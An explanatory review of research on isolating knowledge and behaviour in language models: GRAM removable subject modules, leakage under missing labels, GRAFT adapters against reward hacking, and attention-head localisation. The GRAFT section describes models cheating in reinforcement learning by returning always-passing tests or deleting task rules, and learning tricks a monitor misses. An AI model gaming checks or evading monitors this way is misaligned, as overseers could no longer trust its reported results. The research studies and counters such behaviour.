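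Cloud and colleagues routed the word "California" to a single internal component of a language model. Words they had not routed, such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento", also became associated with that component. They call this effect absorption. If it is reliable, a developer could isolate a subject without labelling every text about it.

### GRAM: a removable module for each subject

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, applied the idea to knowledge that can be used for good or harm, such as detailed virology, which a developer might want to offer to vaccine researchers but not to the public. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), gives each layer a large core that is always active and a small module for each restricted subject. During training, the label on a text, rather than a learned router, determines which module is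 active. Afterwards, the developer switches modules on or off.

Two probabilities control how separate the parts become:

- **Auxiliary spread** applies to texts on a restricted subject. The core and the matching module both process the text, and the module always learns from it, but the core learns from it only with this probability.
- **Core robustness** applies to general texts. With this probability, a randomly chosen module joins the core and learns too, which prepares the core to work with or without modules.

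The second probability has to be moderate. In tests on children's stories, a core that had never trained on general text with a module active got worse when a module was switched on, and a core that always had a module active got much worse when the modules were removed.

Roland and colleagues measured the results with a compute ratio. They recorded how an ordinary model's loss (its error in predicting text) fell during training, then asked how early in training the ordinary model had reached the same loss as the model under test:

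compute ratio = (steps the ordinary model needs to reach that loss) / (steps in its full training)

Suppose the ordinary model's loss on virology papers after s steps is 8 × s^(−0.1), and it trains for 10,000 steps. Its final loss is 3.18. If a model without its virology module has a loss of 3.41 on the same papers, the ordinary model reached that level after about 5,000 steps, so the ratio is 0.5. A 7% increase in loss would thus halve the ratio, so a ratio of 0.5 does not mean that the model has lost half of what it knew about virology.

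The ideal ratio is at least 1 for general text and permitted subjects and 0 for restricted ones. But even a model that has never seen a virology paper has a ratio well above 0 for virology, because general text teaches it most of the grammar and vocabulary that such papers use.

### Does removing a module match leaving out the data?

The natural comparison is data filtering, in which a developer leaves restricted texts out of the training set. The model then cannot learn from those texts, but the developer must train a separate model for each combination of permitted subjects.

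Roland and colleagues first trained a 26-million-parameter model on two million children's stories. They gave separate modules to four of the 48 topics, including alien encounters and deadlines. The table gives average compute ratios. Its last column shows the ratio for removed topics after brief retraining on them, which tests whether the knowledge was really gone.

| Method | General stories | Permitted topic | Removed topics | Removed topics, retrained |
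|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Unlearning after training | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM closely matched filtering, while the unlearning method mostly hid knowledge, which later came back. In one example, the model continued a story about a boy who hears a whirring sound outside his home. The boy found a small glowing alien when the model had the alien module, but saw tiny robots working in the fields when it didn't.

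The next experiment used a model of 800 million parameters and more realistic subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each subject had about 40 million tokens of text, compared with 16 billion tokens of general material. GRAM again performed about as well as filtering, which needed a separate training run for each of the five combinations of subjects.

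A simpler method did about as well as GRAM in most respects. The researchers trained a general model, froze it, and then trained a small removable adapter for each subject. This suggests that a model can keep subjects apart without gradient routing from the start of training. But the adapters worked less well when all four were active, while GRAM's modules did not interfere with one another, even though they had never all been active together in training.

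Roland and colleagues then trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, the compute ratio for removed subjects fell under both GRAM and filtering, while performance on general text held up. The researchers suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, while larger ones learn more that is specific to a subject, so removing a subject affects them more. They ran each method only once at the two largest sizes. The 5-billion-parameter GRAM model also did unexpectedly well on virology, the subject it kept, which they attribute to a change in their training procedure.

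The retraining test used only about half a million tokens per subject at every model size. That was more than a fifth of the subject's training text for the smallest model but about 0.2% for the largest, so the larger models' greater resistance to retraining may partly reflect a weaker test. Roland and colleagues expect that someone with much more data or computing power could recover part of the knowledge, as they could with a filtered model. The researchers also measured only how well the models predicted text, not whether the models could carry out a dangerous task.

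### When some labels are missing

How well filtering works depends on how accurate the labels are. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when labelling misses some texts. They reserved a small part of each layer for the knowledge they planned to remove. Texts labelled as belonging to the target subject updated only this part. Some of the other texts trained the model with the reserved part switched off. The rest, including any target texts that the labelling had missed, trained the whole model as usual.

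Researchers trained a model on stories in English and Spanish, aiming to remove its Spanish afterwards. When a fifth of the Spanish text had no label, the model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the researchers removed the part of the model reserved for Spanish, its Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. They define leakage as the ratio of these two numbers, here 0.7%. Leakage is 100% by definition for a model trained on filtered data, because it learns normally from any Spanish text that the filter misses. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, but these are all very small models.

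Absorption seems to explain the low leakage. When Shilov and colleagues gave the trained model unlabelled Spanish text, the reserved parameters received stronger updates than the others, relative to their size. Training on the labelled texts had apparently made the reserved parameters the easiest place to store more Spanish.

Roland and colleagues found a similar advantage when they hid half the labels from a 400-million-parameter model. The compute ratio for removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with either filtering or adapters. GRAM's ratio on general text was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99.

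Shilov and colleagues also tried to remove biology from a model trained on English Wikipedia, using article labels from an automatic classifier. One filter removed only biology articles, and a stricter one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much less computation an ordinary model would have needed to do equally well, so a higher figure means worse performance.

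| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved part removed | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Biology filtered out | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |

The filters have negative figures for general topics because the filtered models were trained more on everything else to replace the missing articles. Removing the reserved part did the most damage to biology and less to related subjects than the strict filter did. After either method, the model had to be retrained on about 92 million tokens of biology text to catch up with an ordinary model, compared with 13 million after a standard unlearning method.

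### Isolating unintended behaviour

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (October 2026), Ward, Hu and colleagues extended gradient routing from subjects to behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a model sometimes earns rewards by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. Developers can use an automatic monitor to detect and penalise cheating, but the model may then learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Ward, Hu and colleagues used the monitor only to decide which parameters to update.

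Their method, GRAFT, adds a "retain" adapter and a "forget" adapter to a frozen pretrained model. Attempts that the monitor flags train only the forget adapter, and all others train both. Some training uses the retain adapter alone, usually on tasks that do not allow cheating. The researchers delete the forget adapter at the end.

In one experiment, a model with 8 billion parameters had to combine a list of numbers to reach a target and return the test that would check its answer. It could therefore cheat by returning a test that always passes or by deleting the rule that each number may appear only once. The monitor detected only the first trick. When the researchers penalised that trick, the model used the second in about 26% of attempts. With GRAFT, it cheated in up to 38% of attempts during training but almost never after they deleted the forget adapter. On a version of the task that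 made cheating impossible, its success rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

This does not prove that the forget adapter had absorbed undetected forms of cheating, because the model was already earning rewards with the trick the monitor could detect, and the other tricks never became common. Experiments with a much smaller model are more informative, because in some of them undetected cheating occurred throughout training, and deleting the adapter still reduced it.

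Ward and colleagues also trained a model with 32 billion parameters on records of programming tasks. Half of the records contained cheating, and a fifth of those were labelled. When a prompt told the models to cheat, the GRAFT model cheated on none of 99 tasks, while the original model and one trained only on honest records each cheated on about 30%. Deleting an adapter cannot by itself make a model cheat less than it did before training, so the remaining adapter must have changed the model's behaviour too. Without the prompt, most methods produced little cheating. The researchers trained each system only once.

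They also report that GRAFT can delete useful skills because successful attempts train both adapters. In exploratory tests, they did not find the clear separation of updates that Shilov and colleagues saw, so it is uncertain how much of the effect comes from absorption.

### A few attention heads in ordinary models

Ordinary training can also concentrate an ability in a small part of a model. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the components of a transformer that carry information from one token to another. They switched off many random sets of heads and measured the model's score each time. They assumed that only a few heads matter and that their effects roughly add up, which let them estimate each head's effect from 100 to 400 tests instead of testing every head separately.

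The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, after they switched off the five most important heads for each task. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads and Qwen 2.5 7B has 784.

| Task | Llama: this task | Llama: general tests | Qwen: this task | Qwen: general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | −40.6 | −1.0 | −60.5 | −1.0 |
| Programming | −11.7 | −0.7 | −34.9 | −3.7 |
| Swearing | −80.0 | −0.5 | −61.2 | −0.3 |
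| Rhyming | −18.3 | −2.7 | −27.7 | −3.6 |

The heads for mathematics also mattered on a different arithmetic test, so their role was not limited to one set of questions. But when Bair and colleagues kept a task's heads and switched off most of the others, performance was poor. EMO's small groups of experts, by contrast, still worked after the other experts were deleted.

The heads may provide access to knowledge stored elsewhere in the model. Two heads accounted for most of the lost mathematical ability in Llama 3.1 8B, and earlier research had found that one tends to attend to the first number in a calculation and the other to the second. Without them, the part of the model that adds the numbers may still be intact but no longer receive them. Bair and colleagues did not retrain the damaged models, so their results do not show how easily the ability would return.

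Knowledge of hazardous subjects was harder to locate. In Llama 3.1 8B, switching off the most relevant heads had only a limited effect. In two smaller Llama models, switching off a single head reduced scores on both a hazardous-knowledge test and MMLU to chance, but left general language ability intact. Both tests use multiple-choice questions, and the researchers suspect that the head handles this format. A developer who looked only at the hazardous-knowledge score might wrongly conclude that the model had lost the knowledge.

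### What isolation costs

If only one part of a model learns a subject, a developer can remove the subject cleanly, but the other parts cannot use that knowledge. GRAM's auxiliary spread controls this trade-off. The table shows compute ratios from the children's stories at the two extremes of the spread.

| Auxiliary spread | General stories | Permitted topic | Removed topics | Removed topics, retrained |
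|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (core never learns from special topics) | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 1 (core always learns from them) | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

Letting the core learn from every story improved performance on general stories and on the permitted topic. It also left so much knowledge in the core that removing a module had little effect, especially after retraining. Roland and colleagues recommend values between 0.3 and 0.5, which allow some leakage but improve performance.

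Strict isolation can also prevent a model from learning the subject properly. Shilov and colleagues found that an ordinary model could match their Wikipedia model's knowledge of biology with 85% less computation, even before they removed the reserved part. The isolated model would therefore be of little use to the medical researchers who are supposed to have full access. When they used a larger reserved part and looser restrictions, an ordinary model could match the result with 30% less computation before removal and 88% less after it.

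Filtering out only biology articles made the Wikipedia model slightly worse at the neighbouring subjects of medicine, chemistry and the environment, evidently because biology helps a model to learn them. Removing the reserved part instead reduced performance on these subjects more. Absorption may have contributed, since a process that draws unlabelled biology into the removable part could also draw in some medicine. Better labels would not solve this completely, because some knowledge belongs to several subjects, like the swapping rule that addition and multiplication share in the arithmetic task.

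Switching on several modules together may not fully restore what each could have learned from the others. Roland and colleagues showed that GRAM's virology module still worked when the other three were active, but they measured each subject separately. A request for a Lisp program that simulates how a virus copies itself would need two modules that had never worked on the same text. FlexOlmo improved when its experts were combined, which suggests that separately trained parts can sometimes work together on such tasks, though its designers found that the experts first had to be trained alongside the same frozen model.
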